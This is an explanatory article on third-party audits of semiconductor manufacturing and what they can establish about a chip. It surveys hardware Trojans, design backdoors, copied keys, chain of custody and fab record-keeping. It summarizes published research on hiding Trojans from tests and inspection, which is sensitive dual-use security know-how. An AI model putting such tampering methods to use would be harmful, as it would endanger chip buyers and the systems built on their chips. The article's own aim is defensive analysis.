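# Third-party audits of chip manufacturing and what they can prove about a chip

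## What must a buyer trust in a chip, and what is a manufacturing audit?

In a third-party audit of chip manufacturing, someone independent of both the maker and the buyer examines how a chip was made, or the finished chip itself. Buyers want outside help because they cannot see for themselves what is in a chip. A single processor can hold more than a billion transistors, with features measured in nanometres, inside a sealed package. The concern is greatest for military, intelligence and infrastructure systems, and some proposals now call for rival states to check each other's AI hardware in this way.

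The problem comes largely from how the industry divides its work. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), a paper on malicious changes to chips, notes that most companies that design chips no longer own an advanced factory. They send their designs to a foundry (or fab), a factory that makes chips, usually to other companies' designs. Everyone along the way does a great deal of testing. But according to *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, CCC and SRC's report on a 2013 workshop of American academic, industry and government experts, these tests mainly address the question "Does the chip do what it was designed to do?" and seldom "Does it do anything else?" A hardware Trojan, a deliberate, hidden change that alters or weakens a chip's function or leaks information from it, can pass every test of the first kind.

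### From code to delivered part

Baochip-1x, a small security chip that the hardware engineer Andrew Huang put on sale in 2026, is a convenient example because he describes how it was made in *Baochip-1x*, on his website, bunnie studios. The chip began as RTL (register-transfer-level code), the text in which engineers write a chip's logic. The company Crossbar designed most of the chip, and Huang added open-source processor cores in space that Crossbar had left free. Anyone can read the RTL of the parts that compute on data, but the framework that carries data between blocks, the USB interface circuit and the analogue components remain closed.

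Software then converts the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. More software positions and wires the gates to produce the layout, a layered drawing of the chip in a file format called GDSII. The gates are mostly standard cells, which are ready-made designs from the foundry's own library, so the foundry has contributed to the chip before it receives any file. The vendors of the design software have contributed too. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains by the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, points out that a handful of companies own these tools and keep their workings closed.

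The designer now sends the layout to the foundry, in Baochip's case TSMC of Taiwan, and then mostly waits. Each layer of the layout needs a mask, the patterned plate through which the foundry prints that layer on silicon. A specialist firm typically makes the masks. The foundry may adjust the layout so that it prints reliably. It generally consults the designer, but CCC and SRC warn that it can make changes without the designer's knowledge. The foundry then processes the wafer, a disc of silicon, building up many copies of the chip on it layer by layer.

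What happens after the wafer leaves the line depends on the product. For chips that hold secrets, OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, a specification from an open-source security-chip project, sets out the steps:

1. At wafer test, equipment checks each chip electrically and writes an identifier into it. It can also lock the chip for the journey.
2. The wafers travel to a packaging and test company, usually a separate business from the foundry. Someone cuts them into single chips and puts each into its package.
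3. The test company unlocks each chip with a code, tests it again and switches it into its working state.
4. The chip receives its secret keys. Either a secure machine on the factory floor generates them and sends them in encrypted form, or the chip generates its own and lets out only the public half. In both cases the machine signs a certificate vouching for the chip.

Those keys belong to the root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its secret key and attests to the software it runs. OpenTitan's specification does not rely on the foundry or the packaging company to keep a secret, but it assumes that the two will not collude against the procedure that authenticates a chip to the signing machine.

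Flashbots counts as many as ten parties who may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before it reaches its purchaser. Couriers, customs officers and warehouses then handle it during delivery. None of them controls the whole process. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues that this makes it hard to produce strong evidence about an individual part, as opposed to that type of part in general, before a manufacturer builds it into a product.

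### Four claims that can fail separately

"Can I trust this chip?" bundles together several things a buyer may want established:

- The silicon matches the layout.
- The design contains no backdoor.
- No one kept a copy of the chip's secret keys.
- The delivered part is the part that passed the check.

Evidence for one of these is easily taken as evidence for the rest, and it usually isn't.

In a hypothetical attack, someone intercepts the layout file on its way to the foundry and swaps a few logic cells. The chip then contains something the designer never drew, even if the designer's own files are clean, the chip generates its own keys, and the tested part goes straight to the customer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* lists this route alongside a rogue process engineer and a compromised foundry, and says that such changes are hard to discover after fabrication. CCC and SRC reported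 in 2013 that experts considered tampering during fabrication harder, and less likely, than tampering during design.

A real example of a backdoor in the design is the FM11RF08S, a chip for contactless cards that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020 with countermeasures against all known attacks that need only the card. Quarkslab's *MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors* describes how Philippe Teuwen, a researcher at the French security company, found a hardware backdoor while studying the chip. The backdoor let anyone who knew a certain secret key authenticate to the card. Teuwen recovered the key, and SecurityWeek reported that it was the same in all existing cards of that model, which suggests that the backdoor was part of the design. If so, a factory that printed the design perfectly would have included the backdoor, and comparing the silicon with the layout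 would have revealed nothing wrong.

Estonia's national identity card is an example of copied keys. The private key in each card lets its holder give legally binding signatures and vote online, and the security requirements said that the chip must generate it internally. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, analysed the cards' public certificates and found that the manufacturer had generated some private keys outside the chip. In several cases it had loaded the same key into the cards of different people, who could then impersonate each other. Whoever generates a key outside the chip can act as the cardholder without having the card or knowing its PIN, even if the silicon has no flaw and no shipment was diverted. Over 74,000 cards were affected, and about 12,500 of them were still valid when the police moved to replace them, according to *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500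 ID-cards*, a notice on ID.ee, the state's identity-card website. The manufacturer denied any violation, and officials knew of no misuse.

Sometimes a second copy of a key exists by design. The company that prepares a phone's SIM card burns a key into the chip and sends the same key to the network operator, because the two must match. The Intercept (2015) published leaked documents in which the British agency GCHQ described harvesting such keys in bulk on their way from SIM makers to operators. DW's *Gemalto admits it NSA/GCHQ hack* (2015) reported that Gemalto, the largest of those makers and also the manufacturer of the Estonian cards, said an attack had probably occurred but could not have led to a massive theft of keys. Whichever account is right, even a chip made exactly as designed cannot protect its key if someone steals the copy sent to the operator.

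A buyer of an Intel processor, for example, can see little of this. Intel states that it removes all traces of one secret, the root seal key, from its systems after burning it into the processor. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* cites older documentation according to which Intel burns in another secret, the root provisioning key, and also stores it. A stored copy leaves no mark on the chip, so the buyer has only Intel's word that it treats the two keys differently.

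The last claim fails when somebody swaps or alters a good part after the check. Huang's 2019 bunnie studios post, *Why Open Hardware on Its Own Doesn’t Solve the Trust Problem*, describes a cheap way to do this: buy a product, tamper with it, put it back in its original box and return it to the shop, which sells it to the next customer. The part was sound on every other count when it left the factory. An unbroken chain of custody, meaning physical control of the chip between two points in time and a record of who held it, would exclude this. If the chain has a gap, the customer can rarely make up for it by looking at the chip. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on the same blog, Huang complains that vendors of security chips give users no means of inspection, so a user cannot tell a real chip from a fake.

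### What the word "audit" covers

People use "audit" for at least four different activities, and these bear on different claims.

| Form of audit | What the examiner studies | Claims it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Process audit | How a site works: its people, access controls, records and procedures | Matching silicon, copied keys and custody, all indirectly, by showing how hard the site makes a breach. It does not reach backdoors in the design. |
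| Continuous observation of production | Particular batches, with people or instruments watching from masks to packaging | Matching silicon and custody, for as long as the watch lasts. Copied keys, if the watch includes key loading. |
| Product inspection | The chips themselves | Matching silicon, for the chips inspected. Custody, if the inspection leaves the chip usable and the buyer can repeat it on delivery. |
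| Design review | RTL, netlist and layout | Backdoors in the design, and whether the design lets an outsider load or read keys. |

The Estonian cards cast doubt on how much a process audit can detect. Parsovs told Airika Harrik for a 2021 article that keys had been generated outside the cards for five years without security audits discovering it. Margus Arm, deputy head of the state authority for information systems, replied that a procedural audit checks whether a process meets its requirements and cannot detect a fault in the requirements themselves. That seems right as a description of this kind of audit, but it is a weak defence here because the requirement was sound and, on the authorities' own account, the manufacturer broke it. The evidence came from outside the factory, in certificates that anyone could download.

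Product inspection does not rely on paperwork, but it needs a trusted reference to compare the chip with, either the layout or a known-good chip (often called "golden" in the trade). Flashbots points out that a reference chip may carry the same Trojan as the chip being inspected. Using the layout avoids that problem, but it can only reveal changes made after the layout was finished, because a backdoor that was there from the start will also be in the reference. The most thorough inspection also involves delayering, which means removing a chip's layers one by one and photographing each. This destroys the chip, so the buyer cannot receive the one that passed.

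Combining the forms of audit helps most with keys. Flashbots sketches a key store whose only incoming wires run from a random number generator on the same chip, so nobody outside can write to it. A design reviewer can confirm that the drawing has this property, and a product inspector can confirm that a given chip follows the drawing. If both are right, nobody loaded that chip's key from a list, which neither examiner could have established alone. Someone might still have extracted the key later, before the chip was protected.

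### Why publishing the design is not enough

Publishing a design for anyone to inspect works tolerably well for software, but Huang's 2019 post explains why this does not carry over to chips. Software can be checked with hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of symbols, and the smallest change in the file gives a completely different string. Programmers link each contribution to the hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can rewrite reviewed code unnoticed. The developers then sign the finished program, and if the build process is reproducible, an outsider can build it independently and check that the result is identical. Users compute the hash of their downloaded copy just before running it. Even if they have read none of the Linux kernel's more than 25 million lines of code, they can know that their copy is the one experts examined.

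Nobody can compute a hash of a chip. Huang argues that even if the complete mask set of a modern processor were published, you couldn't use it to verify the processor on your desk unless you had a practical way to compare the two, at close to atomic detail, without destroying the chip. At the time, he saw two ways to check a modern chip: delayering it under an electron microscope, or imaging it with an X-ray instrument the size of a building. The check also happens well before the chip is used, which leaves time for tampering. Relying on the chip to check itself doesn't help either, because malicious hardware can forge the result of a hash computation.

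Huang concludes that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware." This is a little too strong, because publication helps with one of the four claims by letting outsiders look for backdoors in the design. Huang himself later made a chip with mostly open RTL. He concedes that he cannot definitively rule out backdoors in its closed parts, but argues that these parts only pass data along and can be tested by comparing their inputs with their outputs. Publication alone does not establish whether the silicon matches the design, who has the keys, or which part arrived in the box.

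Designers can seldom publish a whole chip design. A foundry's design kit, which includes its standard cells, reveals details of its manufacturing process, so foundries supply it under confidentiality agreements that also cover any layout made with it. The most advanced process with an open kit that Flashbots could cite was a 130-nanometre one, when the most advanced processes overall were at around 2 nanometres. For a chip made on a modern process, an outside examiner therefore needs the foundry's consent even to see the layout that the chip is supposed to match.

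## What could be changed during manufacture without the customer noticing?

An attacker at a foundry starts from a finished layout and can change little of it. Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* that the customer would readily notice a bigger chip. Moving existing parts could upset the circuit's timing and delay a job that usually takes about three months. The attacker can still add circuitry in gaps in the layout, or replace or remove some existing circuitry. A Trojan typically has a trigger, which waits for some condition, and a payload, which does the damage.

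What is publicly known about such changes comes largely from researchers who tampered with designs of their own.

### Added circuits

Standard cells usually take up only 60% to 70% of a layout's area, because the wiring needs space too. Design software fills the gaps with cells the chip doesn't need, and an attacker can replace these with malicious circuitry, known as a hardware Trojan. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier examples. The first Trojan aimed at the fabrication stage added about 100 gates to an encryption circuit, so that the chip's power consumption slowly revealed the key. The smallest earlier digital Trojan that gave an ordinary program full control of a processor needed 25 gates and 80 square micrometres, but it fired after only two rare events, so a test might set it off by accident. Yang and colleagues designed a digital version that waited for a long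 run of rare events, and it needed 91 cells and 382 square micrometres. In digital logic, a trigger that is less likely to fire during testing therefore takes up more of the chip, which makes it easier to find by other means.

A2, the Trojan that gave the paper its name, largely avoids this trade-off by using an analogue circuit. The circuit stores a little charge each time a particular wire switches, and the charge leaks away when the switching stops. Normal software rarely switches that wire, but a hostile program can switch it rapidly until the charge passes a threshold. The circuit then flips the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system, which gives the hostile program control of the machine.

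The team had A2 made in silicon, inside an open-source processor on a 65-nanometre process. The trigger measured 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about six millionths of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs set it off. In simulations, the trigger drew at most half a microwatt. The whole chip drew 16 to 24 milliwatts while running the benchmarks, and the readings normally varied by about three microwatts, which is more than the trigger would add.

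Five benchmarks are not a factory test programme, though. Yang and colleagues did not try most published detection methods on the chip, but argued from the methods' known limits. They also doubted that a microscope would reveal the malicious gate, since it looks much like its neighbours. An examiner who has the layout has a better chance, because the layout shows only filler where the chip has a working gate. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues say in their 2013 paper, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, that comparing photographs with the layout is usually a very reliable way to find added transistors and wires.

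Designers can try to leave no usable gaps in the layout, but this has had limited success so far. Trippel and colleagues examined more than 60 layouts of three designs with existing defences applied. Some of the defences did not work, and the effective ones still left tens to thousands of ways to insert a known Trojan.

### Swapped cells and altered doping

An attacker could replace one standard cell with another without adding anything to the chip. A wrong gate in a busy part of the circuit soon produces wrong answers, and the chip fails ordinary tests, so the attacker would look for logic that has little effect on test results. In 2019, Trippel and colleagues knew of no Trojan of this type that anyone had shown to be both stealthy and controllable. Swaps still matter to an auditor because some cells look alike under a microscope but compute different things.

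Changes to doping are even less visible. Manufacturers add traces of other elements to silicon so that it conducts in one of two ways, and transistors need the right type in the right place. Becker and colleagues showed that changing the type in parts of a gate can fix its output at a constant value without altering the wires or the drawn outlines of the transistors, or adding any components.

The researchers worked with layouts and simulations and did not report building a chip. Their main target was a random-number generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered version still produced 128-bit numbers, but each depended on far fewer unknown bits, and the attacker could choose how many. With 32 unknown bits, anyone who knew the fixed values would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which is easy for a computer. To everyone else the output looked random,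 and it passed the standard statistical tests from NIST, the American standards institute. According to the researchers' analysis, it would also pass the generator's built-in self-test, which compares only a 32-bit checksum.

In a second design, researchers altered two gates of an encryption circuit so that its power consumption revealed the key to someone who knew what to look for. Functional tests could not detect the change because the circuit's outputs stayed the same.

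Trippel and colleagues think tests after fabrication can catch doping Trojans, because such Trojans are simple and give the attacker little control. That is plausible for most logic, since a gate stuck at one value is also a familiar manufacturing defect. But according to Becker and colleagues, Intel deliberately left the usual test access out of its random number generator because that access could help an attacker, which left only the self-test to catch a stuck gate.

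*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal the kind of doping change that Becker and colleagues had believed was practically invisible to inspection. The researchers took a chip that used the same principle to make its circuits hard to copy, polished it down to the contacts (the points where the wiring meets the silicon) and put it under the microscope. The electron beam charges the surface, and how quickly the charge drains away depends on the doping underneath, so differently doped areas appear brighter or darker. All four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon could be told apart, although an optical microscope showed hardly any difference.

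However, photographing the contact layer this way can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer. In his conference slides, Sugawara estimated that an encryption core of about 15,000 gates, a small part of one chip, needs 77 images at the lower magnification. At 16 times as many, the core would need more than 1,200. The experiment also used a chip from a 180-nanometre process, which was already old, so the result does not establish how well the method works on the smallest modern transistors.

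### How many insiders would it take?

These experiments don't show whether someone at a foundry would understand a design well enough to alter it, because the researchers had full access to the designs they changed. Yang and colleagues knew what each wire in their processor did. They expect that a foundry employee could work this out from the layout with standard software, or get help from someone on the design side. In *SCARF*, a paper on defences, Eslami, Ghasempouri and Pagliarini (2024) likewise allow for a single rogue engineer with the foundry's design kit and commercial software. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Surreptitiously Tampering with Computer Chips* that doping changes can be made as late as mask-making, since they add no circuits.

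In principle, one person may be enough to make any of these changes, provided that person can alter the mask data after the last check against the customer's file. Adding circuitry changes the masks for both transistors and wiring. A doping change affects fewer masks, and a swapped cell could affect any number in between.

Several readers of Schneier's 2018 post *Adding Backdoors at the Chip Level* found such tampering far-fetched. One wrote that even a few conspirators could not manage it, because they would have to change the factory's workflow and others would notice at once. Another, who claimed some background in chip design, expected quality staff to spot shifts in the electrical measurements taken from every wafer. These comments are anonymous and deserve limited weight. The second also seems to assume that the attacker changes the process for the whole wafer, whereas Becker and colleagues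 changed a handful of transistors and left the process alone. The workflow objection is better, and an auditor could check who can edit mask data and who compares it with the original afterwards.

### Why functional tests miss a circuit that waits

Suppose a Trojan stays dormant until one particular 64-bit value arrives at an input. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a tester who tries N values at random has roughly an N/2^64 chance of triggering it.

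A trillion random tests would therefore have about one chance in 18 million of triggering the Trojan, while the attacker, who knows the value, needs only one try. A machine that ran a billion random tests a second for a year would have about one chance in 585, and it would need about 400 years to reach an even chance. These odds are for one chip with one trigger.

Besides random inputs, factories use inputs that software chooses to exercise as many of the design's gates as possible. But as Becker and colleagues explain, the software can only account for gates in the netlist, and a Trojan added at the foundry isn't there. A Trojan's trigger may also be something other than a value. Eslami and colleagues mention timing and temperature, and A2 responds to how often a wire switches.

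A test could set off the A2 Trojan and still report a pass because, as Yang and colleagues observe, most software runs the same whether or not it has full control of the processor. Matthew Hicks, one of the team, later told Semiconductor Engineering, for its article *Chip Backdoors*, that his laboratory has made Trojans whose triggers depend on the electrical quirks of the individual system. Someone who finds the trigger on one machine may be unable to reproduce it on another that has the same Trojan.

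### Has it ever happened?

As of late 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a Trojan added to a chip at a foundry, though the explicit statements to this effect are somewhat older. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in practice. In the *Chip Backdoors* article, published after the American CHIPS Act of 2022, John Hallman of the design-software company Siemens EDA said there were no openly documented cases of malicious implants, and called this "the party line". Bloomberg Businessweek's disputed 2018 story about Chinese implants concerned motherboards, and the backdoor that Quarkslab found in a contactless-card chip was apparently part of the design.

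The most readily cited counterexample is the ProASIC3, a chip made by Actel, which Microsemi had acquired by then. It is an FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer sets after manufacture and can then lock. In *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported a backdoor among undocumented functions of its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing and debugging chips. The backdoor was in the silicon itself, not in software loaded later.

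According to their slides, the researchers worked through the possible commands on the port and looked for hints in a programming file from the vendor's own software. A secret key protected the function. Extracting it with off-the-shelf equipment would have taken hundreds of years, but they had developed a much more sensitive way to analyse the chip's power consumption. SecurityWeek, citing the researchers' overview, reported that someone with the key could disable the chip or reprogram it even if the user had locked it.

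Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that a draft became public by accident on 28 May, and blogs soon claimed that the two researchers had caught Chinese manufacturers planting backdoors. Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature that would let anyone bypass a user's security, according to New Electronics' *microsemi reacts to proasic3 fpga backdoor claim*.

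Robert Graham of Errata Security (2012) accepted that the function existed but rejected the story that China had put it in a military chip. The researchers had found it by trying undocumented commands, and he objected that people find backdoors in software in much the same way without blaming Chinese spies. He also disputed the "military" label, since armed forces buy many ordinary commercial parts. In a passage that Schneier quotes in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, Graham suggests that Actel may have bought the JTAG block from another company without knowing everything it did, but he bet that Actel knew about the function and regarded it as a debugging feature. He thought it highly improbable that the foundry had added something so complex. He said in ZDNet's *China not behind US military chip backdoor* that whether to call it a security feature or a secret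 backdoor was "open to interpretation".

Graham has the better case on where the function came from. The researchers wrote in their overview that "the manufacturer" had inserted it, which could mean Actel, and the vendor's software contained hints of the unused commands. None of this points to the foundry. If the function was in the design, a factory audit would have missed it, as with the contactless-card chip. Even if the function was meant for debugging, anyone with the key and physical access to the port could override the customer's lock.

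### Would an attacker bother?

Sceptics doubt that an attacker would choose the foundry when there are easier ways to compromise a chip. CCC and SRC's workshop report rated accidental design bugs as a likelier source of vulnerabilities than deliberately inserted Trojans. Hicks, who helped to build A2, expects attackers to try the design stage first, because he considers it a lot easier to put a Trojan into hardware code, or into a block that other companies license, than to add one at the foundry.

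Attacking software is easier still. *A Gloomy Look at the Integrity of Hardware*, a commentary published with a later version of the A2 paper, makes a comparison with the Mirai attack of 2016, in which attackers took over large numbers of webcams and video recorders and used them to overwhelm an important internet service. According to reports at the time, they got in through default passwords that owners could not change. The commentary adds that no foundry would want its customers to learn it was untrustworthy, because its business depends on their confidence.

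This argument is convincing for most attackers, but less so for a state that wants lasting access to a well-defended system, where the easy routes may already be closed. Hicks similarly argues that as one layer becomes more secure, attackers move to the one below.

The lack of publicly known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hallman told Semiconductor Engineering that people in hardware are much more tight-lipped than those in software, so public silence does not mean that backdoors don't exist. Few people can look for them, either. Eslami and colleagues note that delayering is slow and expensive, and examiners can only do it to samples. If, for illustration, ten foundry Trojans were in circulation and each had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would still be about a 90% chance that none of them did.

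Tampering at the foundry is possible and probably rare, but nobody has the data to say how rare. The *Gloomy Look* commentary doubts that a technical defence against A2 will be found. It suggests that a third party trusted by both the foundry and its customers could monitor the foundry, citing the verification of nuclear treaties as a precedent.

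## What can an auditor observe inside a working fab?

An auditor inside a modern fab would see very little of the chips themselves. Wafers travel between closed machines in closed boxes, and a wafer with a Trojan looks like any other. Most of the useful evidence is in records of which file the masks came from, which mask a machine used on which wafers, who logged in, and how many wafers left. For each record, the auditor needs to know what it would reveal and who could have falsified it.

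*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for a German government agency, found that nobody had defined a formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the supply chain. But some sites that make security chips publish outlines of their security measures. Gordon Caffrey of the chip company NXP wrote two of these in 2017. *Site Security Target Toppan Lite* covers a mask shop in Round Rock, Texas, where Toppan makes masks for NXP. *Site Security Target Lite NXP Austin Fab* covers NXP's own fab nearby, which gets its masks from Toppan. Both set out the sites' commitments, which outside evaluators then check.

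### From layout file to mask

The auditor can start by checking that the foundry received the file the customer sent. If the customer's hash of the layout matches one that the foundry computes on receipt, nobody altered the file on the way. The match doesn't rule out changes made earlier on the customer's computers or later on the foundry's. Toppan reduces the later risk by keeping NXP's data encrypted until staff need it.

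The hash is of little use after that, because the foundry changes the file on purpose. In mask data preparation, software turns the layout into instructions for the machine that writes the masks. Many processes print features smaller than the wavelength of the light they use, so corners come out rounded and lines too short. To compensate, optical proximity correction software shifts edges in the mask pattern, adds small squares at corners, and places thin bars beside isolated lines to sharpen them. A plain rectangle in the layout can end up with dozens of edges. The foundry also adds filler, pieces of material that connect to nothing, because wafers polish unevenly where the pattern is sparse. It may also split a dense layer among several masks.

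The result is very large and in a format proprietary to the mask writer, according to Wikipedia's *Mask data preparation*. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Data Preparation Flow For Advanced Technology Nodes* reports corrected files of hundreds of gigabytes for 28-nanometre chips, now an old generation.

An auditor who compares the mask data with the customer's layout will therefore find differences almost everywhere. One way to separate the legitimate differences from the rest is to run the same version of the foundry's software, with the same rules, on the customer's original file and check whether the output matches the mask data exactly. This should expose even one altered transistor. However, the auditor needs access to rules that the foundry guards closely, and the repeat run will reproduce any change hidden in the rules themselves.

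The auditor can also simulate what the masks would print and compare the result with the layout, within some tolerance. This avoids trusting the correction rules but still requires the foundry's model of its own process. Filler needs a separate check that it connects to nothing. Doping masks also need care, because foundries derive some of them from other layers and the customer may never have drawn them.

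Mask shops inspect finished masks for defects by comparing them with the data file, or by comparing neighbouring copies of the chip on the same mask. Both methods catch a speck of dust but miss a Trojan that was already in the data, because the data file and the neighbouring copies all contain it. *Fab Forensics*, a proposal by Bloom, Narahari and Simha for making fabs easier to audit, makes the same point about changes introduced on the workstations where staff edit the files.

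An auditor who arrives after the masks are made may find that the best evidence is gone. Toppan, for example, keeps none of NXP's data once it has made the masks. This is a sensible precaution against theft, but it means that someone outside the mask shop would need to keep a copy of the data, or at least its hash, for an auditor to check.

The masks last longer, but they sometimes leave the fab. AMTC, a mask maker in Dresden, cleans and repairs masks that customers send back, according to BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. A repair can change the pattern, so an auditor should want the mask inspected again when it comes back.

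### On the production line

Fabs process wafers in groups called lots. Tracking software records the machine, mask and recipe used on each lot at every step, so its records would reveal an extra processing step or an unregistered mask. At Austin, the product data system also automatically logs the author, date and time of every change, and nobody can accept a new item they created themselves.

Lot records matter most when an attacker targets only part of a batch. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes a foundry that uses a separate mask to put a Trojan into a few bank cards out of a batch of at least 100, which standard tests will probably miss. Someone must make and load the extra mask, so an auditor can compare the number of masks the mask shop made with the number the fab holds, and check the lot records for unusual mask histories.

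However, a label proves little about what is on the mask. Austin's inspection of arriving masks consists of counting the boxes and, where applicable, checking the shipping list, so a wrong mask with the right label would pass.

A process recipe is the set of instructions a machine follows, such as temperatures, times and doses. An auditor could compare the recipe in the machine with the approved version and discover a change that affects whole wafers, such as one that makes chips wear out early. This comparison would not reveal the doping Trojans that Becker and colleagues designed, which don't change the recipe.

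Between steps, instruments measure properties such as film thickness, line width and how well the layers align, typically at a few places on selected wafers. These measurements reveal drift in the process but would probably miss a handful of altered gates. *ML-enabled assured microelectronics manufacturing*, a US patent (Jacob, Damoulakis and colleagues, 2021), describes building a three-dimensional image of the chip from the fab's measurements and comparing it with one built from the layout, to catch swapped or added masks. The Pentagon's quantifiable assurance programme likewise aims to draw evidence from production data. This can work only if the measurements cover the altered part of the circuit, and ordinary sampling leaves most of a chip unmeasured.

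At wafer test, the Austin fab checks only process control modules, which are small structures placed on the wafer to show whether the manufacturing steps worked. NXP tests the chips' functions at another site. An auditor in the fab could therefore see good electrical results even if the chips' logic was wrong.

Scrap and shipping records help mainly against theft. At every step, Austin counts good and scrapped parts, and each handover needs either an automated check or confirmation by two employees. Staff close a production order only after the totals balance. These counts would reveal missing wafers but not a Trojan, because inserting one doesn't change the number of parts. An auditor could also ask for some of the scrap before the fab destroys it. Rejected wafers from the same lot have normally been through the same masks, and a laboratory can take them apart without destroying chips the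 customer could sell.

Austin's production system records the recipient of each lot. Authorised users can change that entry, so the auditor would also want to see its history. The packaging company then starts its own records. At a plant in Thailand, staff enter the wafers into the plant's system on arrival and give each one a new tracking code, according to a site description published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2016). Someone who swapped wafers between the two sites could leave both sets of records looking complete. An identifier written into each chip at wafer test, as OpenTitan specifies, would make the two sets easier to connect.

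### Tracing a swapped layout file

A foundry employee might replace a customer's clean layout with a doctored copy after receipt but before mask data preparation. In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) found that they could mount the entire attack in a little over an hour, using the procedure engineers normally use to make late corrections to a design. They had a 65-nanometre chip made with four encryption circuits, each containing a Trojan that leaked the key through its power consumption. The attack worked on every sample they tested.

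| Record | What it would show | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's hash of the layout | The clean file | Nobody at the foundry |
| Foundry's hash on receipt | The clean file | An administrator, who would have no reason to |
| Input log for mask data preparation | The doctored file, if the log includes a hash. If it lists only file names, perhaps nothing. | The operator or an administrator |
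| Corrected mask data | A mismatch with a repeat run on the clean file | Anyone who can write to the storage. The mask shop may also delete it as routine. |
| Mask inspection report | No fault, because the doctored data served as the reference | No need to alter it |
| The masks | The doctored circuit | Staff could scrap or replace them after production |
| Lot history, recipes, measurements and wafer test | Nothing unusual | No need to alter them |
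| Login and door records | The employee, or a colleague whose password the employee used | IT and security staff |

Most of the factory's evidence looks normal in this case because the factory processed the wrong file correctly. The swap can be detected only if someone compares the customer's original file with either the input or the output of mask data preparation. An employee who controls both the files and the input log could record the original file's hash in the log, leaving the mask data and the masks as the only direct evidence.

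If different people control the files and the log, the employee needs an accomplice, which is a real but limited obstacle. The collusion threat in Caffrey's account of Austin is an attacker who bribes or extorts one employee, so the fab did not set out to resist two corrupt employees working together.

### Can trusted hardware keep the log honest?

Bloom and colleagues, of George Washington University, propose to take the log out of employees' hands. Each computer that handles the layout would contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with a secret signing key and a register that ordinary software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only add to the register, and the TPM then computes

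new value = H(old value ‖ new data),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the two together. As with the linked hashes that protect software code, nobody can quietly drop or edit an earlier entry. The protocol works as follows:

1. The editing workstation starts its logging software in a protected mode. The register receives a hash of that software, followed by a hash of the customer's layout.
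2. As staff adapt the layout, the software records each edit with the user's login, location and time. The TPM adds these to the register and signs the result. The customer receives the edits and the signature, repeats the calculation from the original layout, and checks that the values agree.
3. The computer that converts the layout into mask data continues the chain and adds a digest, a short summary of the shapes on the masks.
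4. The mask writer adds a serial number for the production run and signs the final value. It prints this evidence on the masks, and so on every chip, either as a pattern in an unused area or as a register that the customer can read through one of the chip's pins.

The entries need little space. A complete entry takes 312 bits: 16 for the login, 8 for the location, 32 for the time and 256 for the hash. Bloom and colleagues estimate 936 transistors per mask for three entries. Printing only the final hash takes less space, but an auditor who finds a mismatch can then tell only that something changed, not where.

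In the swapped-file example, the customer's calculation would no longer match the signed value at the second step. If the foundry had to wait for the customer's approval, the mismatch would appear before anyone made a mask.

The scheme depends on its logging computers, and its assumptions about them are generous. Bloom and colleagues trust the fab's owner but not individual employees, who they assume can load any software but cannot open the computer's case. Someone has to repair the computers, however, and the researchers note that TPMs are not designed to withstand physical tampering. They mention a more secure and more expensive processor as an alternative. The fab also supplies the hash that identifies the genuine editing software. If the person who approves that software is corrupt, they can approve a malicious program, and the customer's check will still pass because the approved program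 ran.

Even if the log is honest, the customer has a huge number of edits to review, because optical correction changes nearly every shape. A signature proves that an edit took place on a certain machine, but not that the edit was harmless. Bloom and colleagues expect the customer to judge the edits with the fab owner's help, which brings back the problem of proprietary rules. They also don't settle what a good digest of the shapes would look like.

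The printed evidence is the weaker half of the proposal. It is meant to hinder someone who loads a mask made elsewhere, but that mask could carry a copy of the expected number, and a customer who reads only the number would not notice the substitution. Bloom and colleagues concede that a resourceful attacker might also find the number and etch over it. The signed records are more useful because the customer receives them outside the foundry, while there is still time to stop production.

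### Trade secrets and the foundry's own machines

A foundry has good reasons to limit what an auditor sees. It competes largely on its recipes and correction rules, and it also holds other companies' designs. TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers in 2024, according to the Alliance for Water Stewardship's *TSMC Hsinchu Fab5 Fab12A Certification Report* (2025), an audit of water use. Anyone sent into the data preparation room by one customer could leak information about the other 521. TSMC's *Information Security* describes the protection of proprietary information as a commitment to customers, shareholders and employees. Toppan's building in Round Rock served many organisations besides NXP, and the evaluation did not cover their work.

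As a compromise, the auditor could run the comparison on the premises and take away only the result and a list of any unexplained differences. If the comparison runs on the foundry's computer, though, the foundry is producing the result of its own audit. The auditor could instead bring a separate computer and leave it behind to be destroyed. The foundry would still supply the rules and the mask data, so the auditor would also need measurements of some of the actual masks to confirm that they were made from that data.

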